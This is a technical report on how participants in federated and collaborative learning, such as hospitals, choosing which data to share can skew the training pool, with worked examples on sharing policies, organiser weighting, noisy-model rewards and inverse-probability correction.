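# Feedback loops in collaborative learning when participants choose what data to share

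## What is a data-sharing feedback loop?

Collaborative learning builds a machine-learning model from data that several parties hold, such as hospitals, banks or phone users. Each participant contributes to the training and receives a version of the model in return. An organiser collects the contributions, trains the model and sends it out. A hospital that sees a few dozen cases of a disease each year can therefore get a model trained on thousands.

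A data-sharing feedback loop arises when a participant uses the model it has just received to guide what data it shares next. That choice changes the training data and therefore the next model, which in turn influences the participant's next choice. Over many rounds, the data the organiser receives can become less representative of the population the model should serve, even though no participant has sent a false record.

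### How a round works

Collaborative learning is either pooled or federated. In pooled learning, the organiser gathers the participants' raw records in one place and trains a model on all of them. In federated learning, each participant keeps its records on its own computers, trains a copy of the model there, and sends back an update, meaning new values for the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions). Daly, Eichner and colleagues date the method to around 2016 in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), when its purpose was to let mobile phones train a shared model while the training data stayed on the device. Hospitals and financial institutions adopted it later.

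Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, use "collaborative learning" only for systems where data never leaves its owner. Vijayan and Low (2024), in *Self-Interested Agents in Collaborative Machine Learning*, also use the term for systems where it does. The wider sense is more useful here because the feedback loop can arise in either kind of system.

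A federated round between organisations has four steps, as Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, lay it out. Participants train locally, they upload the result, the organiser's server combines the uploads into one model, and the participants download it and start again. The system in *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (2026) is about as small as these things get, with one server and three participating sites. The server averages the parameters and weights each site by the number of samples it trained on:

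$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_k w_k\,\theta_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters that site $k$ uploads and $n_k$ for its sample count. If the three sites train on 500, 300 and 200 records, their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the largest site then trains on only 100 of its records, its weight falls from a half to a sixth, and the other two sites' patients have more influence on the model. So a hospital that keeps all its data on site still shapes the model by choosing which records to train on.

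The pooled version follows the same cycle. In Vijayan and Low's framework, new data arrives in batches. Each participant sends part of its batch to the organiser, which trains on the data it receives and sends each participant a model. The participant adapts that model to the records it did not share, tests how well the result works for its own purposes, and uses the score to adjust what it is likely to send next time. This adjustment makes the process a feedback loop. Without it, a participant might still share selectively, but it would do so in the same way every round, regardless of the model.

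Vijayan and Low suggest that a hospital may hold data back because it wants to keep a research advantage, worries about exposing sensitive information, or doubts that other participants' data is very relevant to its own patients. However, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people with experience of federated projects between organisations, and all of them said their projects run under legal contracts, which cover matters such as the training protocol, expectations about data and penalties for violations. The networks also tend to require roughly equal contributions from everyone. A hospital can still decide which records fill its quota, but models that assume participants choose freely every round probably don't describe most federations running in 2025 well.

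### Two types of case

Describing the drift exactly takes a few definitions. A loss function scores a single prediction: it compares the model's output with the true outcome and returns a number, larger for worse errors. Risk is the average loss over some distribution of cases. Write $\theta$ for the model, $x$ for what the model sees of a patient (age, blood pressure, a scan) and $y$ for the outcome it should predict. The global distribution $\mathcal{D}$ covers all the cases the organiser wants the model to handle, whether or not anyone shares them. A model's global risk is

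$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big],$$

the expected loss on a case from that distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly, since nobody holds $\mathcal{D}$, only samples.

The organiser holds the shared pool, which is the data that arrives in a round. What the pool contains depends on each participant's sharing policy, the rule for choosing which records to send. These rules often involve chance, so under a given policy each record has a selection probability, which is its chance of reaching the organiser.

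Suppose each hospital in a group holds equal numbers of two types of case, A and B, and the patients the model will eventually serve are split the same way. Every round, each hospital sends only one type, choosing A with probability $q$ and B otherwise. A type-A record then has selection probability $q$, and a type-B record has $1-q$. On average, type A makes up a fraction $q$ of the pool, so the pool matches the global distribution only when $q = 1/2$.

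Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the model's average loss on the two types. Its global risk is $\tfrac12 L_A + \tfrac12 L_B$. Its pool risk, the expected loss on the pool that forms after the hospitals have seen the model, is

$$q(\theta)\,L_A + \big(1-q(\theta)\big)\,L_B,$$

where $q(\theta)$ records that the hospitals' choice depends on the model they received. Suppose the model has an average loss of 0.10 on type A and 0.30 on type B, and the hospitals respond to it by sending type A nine times out of ten. The global risk is 0.20. The pool risk is 0.12. An organiser who tests the model only on incoming data will think it 40 per cent better than it is. The next model will also learn from nine type-A cases for every type-B case, which gives it little reason to improve on type B.

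Because the equal split gives the hospitals data that match the global distribution from the start, any systematic mismatch in the pool must come from their sharing policies. In most real collaborations, the participants' combined data would not match the target distribution even if everyone shared everything. *Beyond Non-IID* (Xie, Su and Mi, 2026) describes mobile systems in which the people who opt in form a narrow demographic group, while the finished model must serve a much broader one. That mismatch comes from who joined and exists before anyone makes a strategic choice.

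### Kinds of distribution shift

Researchers call a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use a distribution shift. The usual classification starts from two ways of splitting the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out as

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

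Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. Different patients arrive, but a given set of symptoms still indicates the same illness. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a triage system that changes which patients arrive at a hospital. Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$ while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. The medical example in *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) is a prevention campaign that makes an infection rarer without changing how infected people present. Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. When a model flags patients at high risk of readmission and the hospital responds with follow-up care that keeps them out, the same features no longer predict the same outcome. Concept shift is perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because $P(Y\mid X)$ is what a supervised model tries to estimate.

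Covariate shift and label shift can also occur together, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism that assuming only one of them is insufficient for common tasks.

Selective sharing can produce any of these shifts, depending on what a hospital bases its choice on. If A and B are age groups and age is an input to the model, a preference for type A causes covariate shift in the pool. If A and B are the diagnoses the model should predict, the same preference causes label shift. If a hospital chooses by input and outcome together, for example by sharing older patients' records only when they recovered, the pool will associate old age with recovery, even though the actual relationship between age and recovery hasn't changed.

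In *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) call differences between participants "shift" and changes within one participant over time "drift". Sharing policies can create both even when the underlying data doesn't differ or change. Two hospitals with identical patients look different to the organiser if one prefers to share type A and the other type B, and a single hospital looks different from round to round as it revises its policy.

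### Shift from outside and shift from the learner

The classification above leaves out the cause of a shift, which matters more for feedback loops. The literature calls a shift exogenous if it comes from outside the learning system and endogenous if the learner causes it. An ageing population, for example, is an exogenous cause because it changes a hospital's case mix whether or not anyone trains a model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an endogenous example, in which a navigation service recommends the fastest road and the road then fills with drivers who took the advice. Performative prediction is the theory of endogenous shift.

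Most real cases mix the two. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time $t$ as a blend,

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t,$$

in which $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ responds to the deployed model, $P_t$ changes for reasons of its own, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the proportion. A bad flu season belongs in $P_t$. A hospital that sends fewer type-B cases because of the model it just received belongs in $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The organiser may see the same thing in both situations, a pool with less of type B in it, but the situations call for different responses. Against outside shift, retraining on the newest data is a sensible way to keep up. When the model itself causes the shift, each retraining also changes the next batch.

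The sharing loop is an unusual kind of learner-caused shift. In the readmission and navigation examples, the model changes what happens to people, whereas in a sharing loop the patients, their illnesses and their outcomes can stay the same while the set of records that reaches training changes. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) has a related category for loops in which decisions affect which individuals get sampled from the population. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar loop in which a lender approves loans with a model and later retrains it on approved loans only. The lender's own decisions filter the data, so the lender at least knows the rule. In collaborative learning, each participant filters by a private rule, and the organiser sees only the records they share.

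### Four things a participant can do

Participants can respond to a model in four ways that are easy to run together.

A participant can choose which items to share, as the hospitals above do when they choose between type A and type B. The amount it shares may stay constant while the mix changes.

A participant can choose how much data to contribute. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, imagine a government that requires makers of self-driving cars to share their driving data. Each firm pays for the data it collects but benefits from everyone's, so it may collect less and rely on the others, which economists call free-riding. In the paper's model, all the data comes from one distribution, so contributing less shrinks the pool without skewing it.

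A participant can also leave. *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning* (Han, Patel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a government agency that recruits several dozen hospitals to study the long-term effects of COVID-19. A hospital that already has a model good enough for its own patients has little reason to keep paying for data collection and computing, so it withdraws permanently, and later training rounds no longer include its patients' data.

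Finally, a participant can falsify data by inventing records or lying about the ones it has. One proposed method for choosing participants in federated learning has each of them report how far its data is from a target mix. As *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies* (2025) acknowledges, a malicious participant could report a tiny distance every time and be chosen for training far more often than it should be.

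This report is about participants choosing which data to share, how much to share, and whether to leave. Deliberate poisoning, where someone submits false data to damage or steer the model, is a different problem. A defender can look for false data. But when a hospital sends only genuine type-A cases, the problem is the missing type-B cases, and inspecting the records it sent will not turn up a bad one.

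### Converge, stall and mislead

A loop converges when another round of sharing and retraining leaves both the models and the sharing policies practically unchanged. Otherwise it may cycle, with the pool swinging towards type A, then type B, then back. Convergence does not guarantee good models. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, under learner-caused shift in general, a model can be the best fit to the data its own release produces even though another model, if released instead, would have done better on the data that resulted.

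A loop stalls when progress stops because participants have left or share less, leaving the organiser with little useful new data to train on. The global risk is still high, but from the outside a stalled loop can look like one that has converged, because the model has stopped changing in both cases.

A loop misleads when it settles with a low pool risk and a high global risk. In the hospital example, the organiser measures a risk of 0.12 on incoming data, while the risk for the model's real patients is 0.20. If the hospitals keep sending type A nine times out of ten, collecting more data will only make the organiser more certain of the 0.12.

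## How does a participant learn what to share?

Vijayan and Low released their framework in December 2024 and revised it in February 2025. It has one algorithm for participants and another for the organiser, who also decides the quality of the model each participant gets back. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each algorithm approaches a point where small adjustments stop helping. The paper has no experiments, so readers have to work out how the loop behaves from the equations.

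### One round for a participant

Each round, a participant divides its new batch into a fixed number of partitions and ranks them from most to least valuable by its own criteria. In the paper's fraud-detection example, one participant might rank fraudulent transactions highest, while another prefers transactions from high-risk merchants such as online electronics retailers. Each participant then sends one partition and keeps the rest. The framework therefore cannot represent a participant that shares everything, shares nothing or quits, unless some partitions are empty.

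The sharing policy gives each partition $s$ a preference score $\nu(s)$, and a softmax function turns the scores into selection probabilities:

$$\pi_\nu(s) = \frac{e^{\nu(s)}}{\sum_j e^{\nu(j)}}.$$

The participant is more likely to send the organiser a partition with a higher score, but every partition has some chance of being sent. It needs this variety because it doesn't know what the other participants are sharing. It can only try different partitions and look at the model that comes back.

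When the model arrives, the participant splits the data it kept into a larger part for training and a smaller part for testing. It fine-tunes the model on the larger part, meaning that it continues training from the parameters it received, and measures the error $e_s$ on the smaller part. Its aim is a policy with a low expected error,

$$G(\nu) = \sum_s \pi_\nu(s)\,\mathbb{E}[e_s].$$

The difficulty is that the participant only observes the error for the partition it sent. Policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning, gets round this. Because $\nabla \pi_\nu(s) = \pi_\nu(s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\nu(s)$, the slope of $G$ is an average over the participant's own random choices:

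$$\nabla G(\nu) = \mathbb{E}\big[e_s\,\nabla\log\pi_\nu(s)\big].$$

So one observed error, multiplied by $\nabla\log\pi_\nu(s)$, is an unbiased estimate of the slope. For the softmax policy, $\nabla\log\pi_\nu(s)$ equals $\mathbf{1}_s - \pi_\nu$, where $\mathbf{1}_s$ has a 1 in position $s$ and zeros elsewhere. With a step size $b$ between 0 and 1, the update is

$$\nu_{\text{new}} = \nu - b\,e_s\,(\mathbf{1}_s - \pi_\nu).$$

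The paper describes maximising performance and suggests accuracy or recall as the score, but its equations minimise the score. If a participant used accuracy in the equations as printed, it would learn to share whatever gave it the worst model. Treating the score as a measure of error resolves the inconsistency.

Take a hospital whose two partitions are the type-A and type-B cases from the earlier example. It starts with $\nu = (0,0)$, so it sends each type half the time, and uses $b = 0.1$. In the first round it happens to send type A and ends up with an error of 0.30. The new scores are

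$$(0,0) - 0.1 \times 0.30 \times (0.5,\,-0.5) = (-0.015,\ 0.015),$$

and the chance of sending type A next time falls from 0.5 to about 0.4925. If it had sent type B and found an error of 0.10, the scores would have become $(0.005, -0.005)$ and the chance of type A would have risen to about 0.5025.

In both cases the partition the hospital just sent becomes less likely, because errors are never negative. The hospital learns only because type A loses more probability per draw than type B. This works on average, but the learning is erratic. The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is to subtract a running average from the error before updating, so that a lower-than-usual error makes a partition more likely.

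Learning is also slow. The paper's convergence proof sets $b = 1/\sqrt{T}$ for a run of $T$ rounds, so $b$ is 0.1 for a hundred rounds. If the two errors stayed at 0.30 and 0.10 throughout, the chance of sending type A would be about 0.3 by the end. A hospital that shares data monthly would need more than eight years to complete those hundred rounds.

### The test changes with the choice

The problem with those two errors is that the hospital measured them on different types of cases. When it sends its type-A cases, it has only type-B cases left, so it fine-tunes and tests on type B. When it sends type B, it tests on type A.

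Suppose the fine-tuned model has an error of 0.10 on type A and 0.30 on type B whichever partition the hospital sends. The choice then doesn't affect the quality of the hospital's model. The hospital's policy will still shift towards sending type B, because the model is then tested on type A, where its error is lower. This effect could easily dominate in a large collaboration, where one partition from one hospital barely changes the shared model.

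Vijayan and Low want the test data to change with each batch so that the evaluation keeps up with new cases. If the hospital set aside a random sample of the whole batch before partitioning it, the test would stay current and its mix of cases would not depend on which partition the hospital sent.

### How the organiser weights participants

In the three-site sepsis system, each site's weight in the model came from its sample count. Here the organiser learns the weights. Participant $i$ has a score $\omega_i$, which starts at zero, and a softmax again turns scores into weights that add up to one:

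$$h_i = \frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_j e^{\omega_j}}.$$

The organiser splits each participant's shared data into a training part and a validation part. It trains the model to minimise $\sum_i h_i L_i(\theta)$, where $L_i$ is the average loss on participant $i$'s training part. It chooses the scores to minimise a separate function,

$$M(\omega) = \sum_i \omega_i\,\bar e_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \omega_i^2,$$

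where $\bar e_i$ is the model's average error on participant $i$'s validation part. The regularisation constant $\lambda$, which is at most 0.5, keeps the scores from running off towards minus infinity. The derivative of $M$ with respect to $\omega_i$ is $\bar e_i + \lambda\omega_i$, and setting it to zero gives

$$\omega_i = -\frac{\bar e_i}{\lambda}.$$

If two participants have errors of 0.1 and 0.4, and $\lambda = 0.5$, their scores settle at $-0.2$ and $-0.8$ and their weights at about 0.65 and 0.35. The ratio of participant $i$'s weight to participant $j$'s is $e^{(\bar e_j - \bar e_i)/\lambda}$, so a smaller $\lambda$ makes the weights more unequal. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the same errors give weights of about 0.95 and 0.05.

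The best weights depend on the model, and the model depends on the weights. Problems with this structure are called bilevel optimisation. The organiser handles it by alternating: it takes several training steps on the model with the weights fixed, then one step on the scores with the model fixed. With step size $\beta$, the score update is

$$\omega_i \leftarrow (1-\beta\lambda)\,\omega_i - \beta\,\bar e_i.$$

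At $\beta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, each score keeps nine-tenths of its old value, so the influence of any one round halves in six or seven rounds. Vijayan and Low designed the scores this way so that a participant's record counts as well as its latest batch.

The weight measures how well the model already fits a participant's data, which can be nearly the opposite of what it is meant to reflect, how valuable that data is. A hospital with unusual patients will tend to have a high validation error and so a low weight, which means the organiser trains less on its cases and the error stays high. A hospital that sends only easy cases gets a high weight. The weighting is also meant to limit the influence of malicious data, on the expectation that such data will produce high errors. This may often work, but the same rule penalises unusual genuine data.

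*Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) treats the population the model will serve as an unknown mixture of the participants' distributions and looks for a model that does well on any mixture. If every mixture is possible, the worst one for a given model is the distribution of the participant with the highest error. With two participants whose errors are 0.1 and 0.4, training would concentrate on the one with 0.4.

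Each participant is judged on its own data partly because a common test set is hard to agree on. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes two hospitals that pool data to predict diabetes. One cares most about accuracy for female patients, the other about accuracy for young patients. The paper's solution is to value data by information gain, which is how much the data reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. Data unlike everyone else's can score highly on that measure but would probably score badly under the fit-based rule.

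The example error function in Vijayan and Low's paper has a further quirk. For a case with label $y$ it is

$$m = 1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-y f}},$$

where $f$ is the model's predicted probability that the case is positive. A positive case that the model predicts with complete confidence gets an error of 0.27. A negative case that it predicts with complete confidence gets 0.5. So even if the model were perfect, a hospital that shared only positive cases would get a weight of 0.61 (again with $\lambda = 0.5$), and one that shared only negative cases would get 0.39. This is easy to repair by coding the labels as $+1$ and $-1$ and using the model's raw score in place of the probability. But anyone who implemented the example as written would be paying participants to share positive cases.

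None of this is obviously compatible with Vijayan and Low's assumption that the weights make up for selective sharing and steer training towards the global distribution. The convergence proof for the organiser depends on that assumption.

### Noisy models as rewards

The weights also determine what each participant receives. The organiser trains one model and adds random noise to every copy it sends out, with less noise for participants with higher weights. Participant $i$ gets

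$$\theta^i = \theta + \eta^i, \qquad \|\eta^i\| \le 1 - g(h_i),$$

where the organiser draws $\eta^i$ uniformly from a ball of that radius. The distortion function $g$ rises from 0 to 1 and lets the organiser adjust how strongly weight affects noise. If $g(h) = h$, the participants with weights 0.65 and 0.35 get noise radii of 0.35 and 0.65. One of the paper's alternatives, $g(h) = 2h - h^2$, gives radii of about 0.13 and 0.42, which is less noise for both but a larger ratio between them.

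This approach is appealing because the organiser trains a model only once and can then produce the different rewards with almost no extra computation. Chen, Koutris and Kumar (2018), in *Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace*, had used the same method to sell models. A broker trains the best model it can and adds more noise for buyers who pay less.

However, the fixed radius works poorly in large groups, because the weights add up to one and each participant's weight shrinks as more join. In a group of fifty, half with an error of 0.1 and half with 0.4, the radii under $g(h) = h$ are 0.974 and 0.986, so everyone gets nearly the maximum noise and good contributors get hardly any advantage. A much steeper distortion function can restore the gap (the paper's exponential form with its parameter set to 50 gives 0.27 and 0.49), but the organiser would have to retune it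 whenever the group changed size.

The radius also does not account for the scale of the parameters. For example, a logistic regression model might predict a disease partly from age, measured in either decades or years. The two versions are equivalent before noise is added. But if the noise raises the age coefficient by 0.1, a 60-year-old whose true risk is 50 per cent gets a prediction of 65 per cent from the model that uses decades and 99.8 per cent from the one that uses years.

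Neural networks have the same problem in a less visible form. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* that multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the behaviour of a common type of network unchanged. Changing weights by one unit will have little effect if they are large, but can be catastrophic if they are much smaller than one. To plot how a network's loss responds to random changes, they scaled each change to the size of the weights it affected. An organiser could scale its noise in the same way.

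Participants can also remove some of the noise by averaging the copies they receive once the shared model has nearly stopped changing, because each round's noise is a fresh draw. Averaging four copies halves the typical size of the noise. The participant with a radius of 0.65 would then have a model about 0.32 away from the original, slightly closer than the 0.35 its favoured partner gets in a single round. Chen and colleagues worked out that a seller must charge at least half as much for a copy with twice the noise variance, or buyers will get two cheap copies and combine them. Collaborative learning has no price to adjust, and the penalty for sharing poorly weakens as the loop settles.

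Fine-tuning has a similar effect. A participant with plenty of unshared data can remove much of the noise's effect by training on that data, and withholding more gives it more data to train on. The 2020 scheme by Sim and colleagues avoids this because the organiser trains a separate model for each participant and adds noise only to the outcomes in the other participants' data. The participant's own records are used without noise, so it gains nothing by training on them again.

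That scheme also sets the amount of noise more carefully. Each participant's reward depends on its Shapley value, which is its average marginal contribution over every order in which the participants could have joined. The organiser searches for the noise level that produces a model of the right value, and the largest contributor gets a model with no noise. In one of the paper's examples, two participants have data worth 7 and 5 alone and 8 together. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3. If the first gets the full model, worth 8, strict proportionality would give the second a model worth $8 \times 3/5 = 4.8$, which is less than the 5 it could get alone. So Sim and colleagues raise the ratio to a power $\rho$ below 1. At $\rho = 0.5$, the second participant gets a model worth about 6.2, so it has a reason to stay. Vijayan and Low's framework doesn't check whether a participant's noisy model is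 better than the one it could train by itself.

Some evidence also suggests that adding noise is a poor way to ration model quality. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with tempering, a Bayesian method that makes all the data count for less by raising its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. In a synthetic experiment, tempering consistently lowered the value of the reward, but adding more noise did not, which makes it hard to find the right amount of noise. On synthetic data, California house prices and diabetes records, with three participants each time, tempered models also made better and less variable predictions than noisy models of the same nominal value. These were Bayesian regression models trained in a single round, so the result may not carry over to neural networks in a repeated loop. Low is also an author of this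 paper, which predates the framework that uses noise.

### What the hospital ends up learning

The hospital with type-A and type-B cases has two conflicting incentives. The organiser's weights favour the type that the model already fits, so the hospital should receive less noise if it sends type A. The hospital's own test favours sending type B, because the hospital then tests itself on type A.

The noise incentive is weak within any single round. Suppose the hospital is one of two participants, with $\beta = 0.2$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $g(h) = h$. If it sends type A, with a validation error of 0.10, instead of type B, with 0.30, its score ends the round 0.04 higher. That raises its weight by at most 0.01 and shrinks its noise radius by the same amount. If it kept sending type A for many rounds, its score would end up 0.4 higher, and its weight would rise by about 0.1 if the two participants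 started with equal weights. But the policy update links each choice only to the error in that same round, so the hospital credits the delayed benefit of past choices to whatever it is sending when the benefit arrives.

The difference in test difficulty, by contrast, is 0.20 and shows up immediately. The hospital will gradually shift towards sending type B unless a tiny reduction in noise makes an enormous difference to the model.

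This drift towards type B may help the shared model, which is weak on type B. If more type-B training data reduces that error, the two tests become equally hard and the drift stops. But if type B is hard because its outcomes are inherently unpredictable, more data won't make the tests equally hard, and the hospital will keep moving towards type B without benefiting anyone. Drawing the test sample from the whole batch would remove this pressure, leaving only the small noise advantage of sending type A and whatever real difference the hospital's choice makes to the model.

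## Why does the shared data stop matching the global distribution?

A record reaches the organiser only if a participant holds it and that participant's sharing policy selects it. Both conditions can make the shared pool differ from the global distribution, but only the selection changes in response to the model.

Write $z=(x,y)$ for a record and $p_i(z)$ for the density of participant $i$'s local data, meaning how common records like $z$ are in it. Let $\sigma_i(z,\theta)$ be the selection probability of $z$ once the participant has received the model $\theta$. The product of the two gives how often the participant sends such a record, and dividing by the total turns the result back into a density:

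$$q_i(z,\theta) = \frac{p_i(z)\,\sigma_i(z,\theta)}{\int p_i(z')\,\sigma_i(z',\theta)\,dz'}.$$

The pool mixes these densities over participants,

$$q(z,\theta) = \sum_i c_i(\theta)\,q_i(z,\theta),$$

where $c_i$ is the fraction of the pool that comes from participant $i$.

Vijayan and Low describe the same dependence in words. In their framework, $\sigma_i$ is the softmax probability of the partition that contains $z$. Because participants send whole partitions, the formula gives an average over many rounds, and any single round can differ greatly from it.

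The model affects $\sigma_i$ and also $c_i$, because a hospital that shares less makes up less of the pool. It does not affect $p_i$, the hospital's own data. If a hospital shares every record with the same probability, $\sigma_i$ cancels and $q_i = p_i$, so its sample is smaller but not skewed.

### Two sources of mismatch

Suppose type 1 patients have the disease the model should detect, type 0 patients don't, and each type makes up half of the global distribution. The table lists four hospitals and the data each one sends.

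| Type 1 in the hospital's records | Type-1 records it shares | Type-0 records it shares | Type 1 in the data it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 50% |

A balanced hospital that withholds most of its type-1 records sends the same mix as a hospital that sees few type-1 patients and shares at random. The organiser can't tell from the data which hospital is which. But the balanced hospital already has the missing records and could send them, whereas the other would have to find new patients. The mix that the balanced hospital shares may also change when it receives a different model.

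Selective sharing can cancel a mismatch between local data and the global distribution. The hospital where 20 per cent of records are type 1 ends up sending a balanced set because it favours sharing those records. This balance is accidental and lasts only while the hospital's preferences stay the same.

### Undoing the selection

Suppose the balanced hospital has 500 records of each type and shares 10 per cent of type 1 and 40 per cent of type 0. The organiser receives 50 type-1 records and 200 type-0 records. If it knows the two probabilities, it can count each type-1 record 10 times and each type-0 record 2.5 times, which restores the original 500 of each. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, gives each record a weight of one divided by its selection probability. If the model's average loss is 0.30 on type 1 and 0.10 on type 0, the unweighted average over the pool is 0.14,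 while the weighted average is 0.20, the true global risk.

The method works because the selection formula is easy to invert. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, use Bayes' rule to write the original density as

$$p(z) = \frac{\bar\sigma}{\sigma(z)}\,q(z),$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the overall fraction of records shared, here 0.25. Their weights for the example are 2.5 and 0.625, which give 125 of each type. Only the ratio between the weights affects which model fits best, so the organiser doesn't need to know $\bar\sigma$.

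The weights correct only for how participants choose which data to share. If 20 per cent of a hospital's own records are type 1, even perfect weights will produce a sample that is 20 per cent type 1, whatever the global proportion is.

Restored counts also get less reliable as selection gets stronger. If the hospital shares each of its 500 type-1 records independently with probability $\sigma$, the restored count is right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$.

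| Selection probability | Records expected | Weight of each | Standard deviation of the restored count | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 2.5 | 27 | almost zero |
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 67 | almost zero |
| 1% | 5 | 100 | 222 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 707 | 61% |

At 1 per cent, about five patients represent half the population, and one unusual patient among them can change the model a lot. The organiser could cap the weights, but with a cap of 20, these patients would count as only 100 cases on average instead of 500.

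Sending whole partitions makes this much worse. If the hospital has a 1 per cent chance of sending all 500 type-1 records and otherwise sends none, the standard deviation for a single round is about 4,975. The organiser would have to average over 500 rounds to bring that back down to 222.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) repeats a warning from Liu and Ziebart that weighting errors can become excessively large when selection is strong. Cortes and colleagues bound the extra error that arises when the organiser has to estimate the selection probabilities. For a family of methods that includes kernel ridge regression, this error is at most proportional to $B^2/\sqrt{n_0}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where $B$ is the largest inverse selection probability and $n_0$ is the number of times the rarest kind of training record appears in a reference sample. If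 the smallest selection probability falls from 10 to 1 per cent, $B^2$ grows a hundredfold, and keeping the same bound requires ten thousand times as much reference data. This is a worst case, and real errors may grow more slowly.

If a record has no chance of being selected, no weight can correct for its absence. The pool is the same whether the hospital withheld 500 type-1 patients or 50,000, and regardless of what happened to them. Cortes and colleagues therefore assume that every possible record has some chance of selection.

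A sharing policy that learns may well move towards zero. For a participant with two partitions, the slope of its expected error with respect to the first partition's preference score is

$$\pi(1)\,\pi(0)\,(e_1 - e_0).$$

The slope is zero when the two errors are equal, but it also approaches zero as either probability does. Vijayan and Low prove only that the slope becomes small, so a policy that almost never shares one type of data can count as converged.

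The softmax slows this down. With the earlier example's errors of 0.30 and 0.10 and a step size of 0.1, the probability of the worse choice falls to 10 per cent after roughly 330 rounds and to 1 per cent after roughly 2,700, but it never reaches zero. If a participant instead always picked the partition that had scored best, that probability would drop to zero immediately, and the organiser would lose the data it needs to correct the pool.

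### Who knows the selection probabilities?

Economists have long dealt with selected samples. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, developed a correction and applied it to women's labour supply. A survey records wages only for women who work, and the decision to work depends partly on the wage a woman could earn. The method first estimates each woman's chance of working from characteristics such as whether she has children, then adds a term based on that chance to an ordinary wage regression.

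The first step estimates the chance of selection, which requires data on women who don't work. The survey includes these women but not their wages, so the sample is censored. An organiser usually has a truncated sample, in which a withheld record leaves no trace. The organiser doesn't know the age of a patient whose record is withheld, or even that the patient exists, so it can't estimate the chance of selection.

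In machine learning, the usual substitute is a reference sample from the true distribution, without outcomes. The organiser groups similar records and compares how many of each group appear in the training data and in the reference sample. Cortes and colleagues tested this on nine regression data sets after removing training records with a known, input-dependent bias. Weights from the true probabilities and weights estimated from groups both lowered the average error on all nine. On one of the bank data sets, the normalised error fell from 0.903 to 0.610 with true probabilities and to 0.635 with estimated ones. Kernel mean matching, which chooses weights so that the average features of the two samples agree, did worse than no correction on four of the nine. The results probably overstate the benefit of weighting in general, because for each data set the researchers reported the bias, out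 of ten random ones, for which ideal weights helped most.

This kind of estimate also requires selection to depend only on the inputs. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) distinguishes this case from selection that depends only on the outcome and from "missing not at random", where selection may depend on both. A hospital can see both when it chooses what to share, so we should expect the last case, which is the hardest. *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) gives a method for it, but if the training set contains only selected records, the method still needs unlabelled records from the target distribution. The organiser would have to get those from a source that isn't filtered by the participants' sharing policies.

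The participants are better informed because, in Vijayan and Low's framework, each one computes its softmax probabilities before it draws a partition. It could therefore send the relevant probability along with the data. A hospital that had a 0.1 probability of sending type 1 records would attach that number, and the organiser would weight the records by 10. The framework doesn't include this step, which would depend on participants reporting their probabilities honestly.

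Active learning is a setting where the learner already has these numbers. The learner starts with many unlabelled records and chooses which ones to pay an expert to label, usually the ones it expects to learn most from. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive a weight for the $m$-th record chosen,

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right),$$

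where $N$ is the number of available records, $M$ is the number the learner labels and $q_m$ is the probability with which it made that choice. Under random choice, $q_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ and every weight is 1. A record that was half as likely as under random choice gets a weight close to 2 when $M$ is much smaller than $N$. The formula differs from a plain inverse probability because the learner never picks the same record twice.

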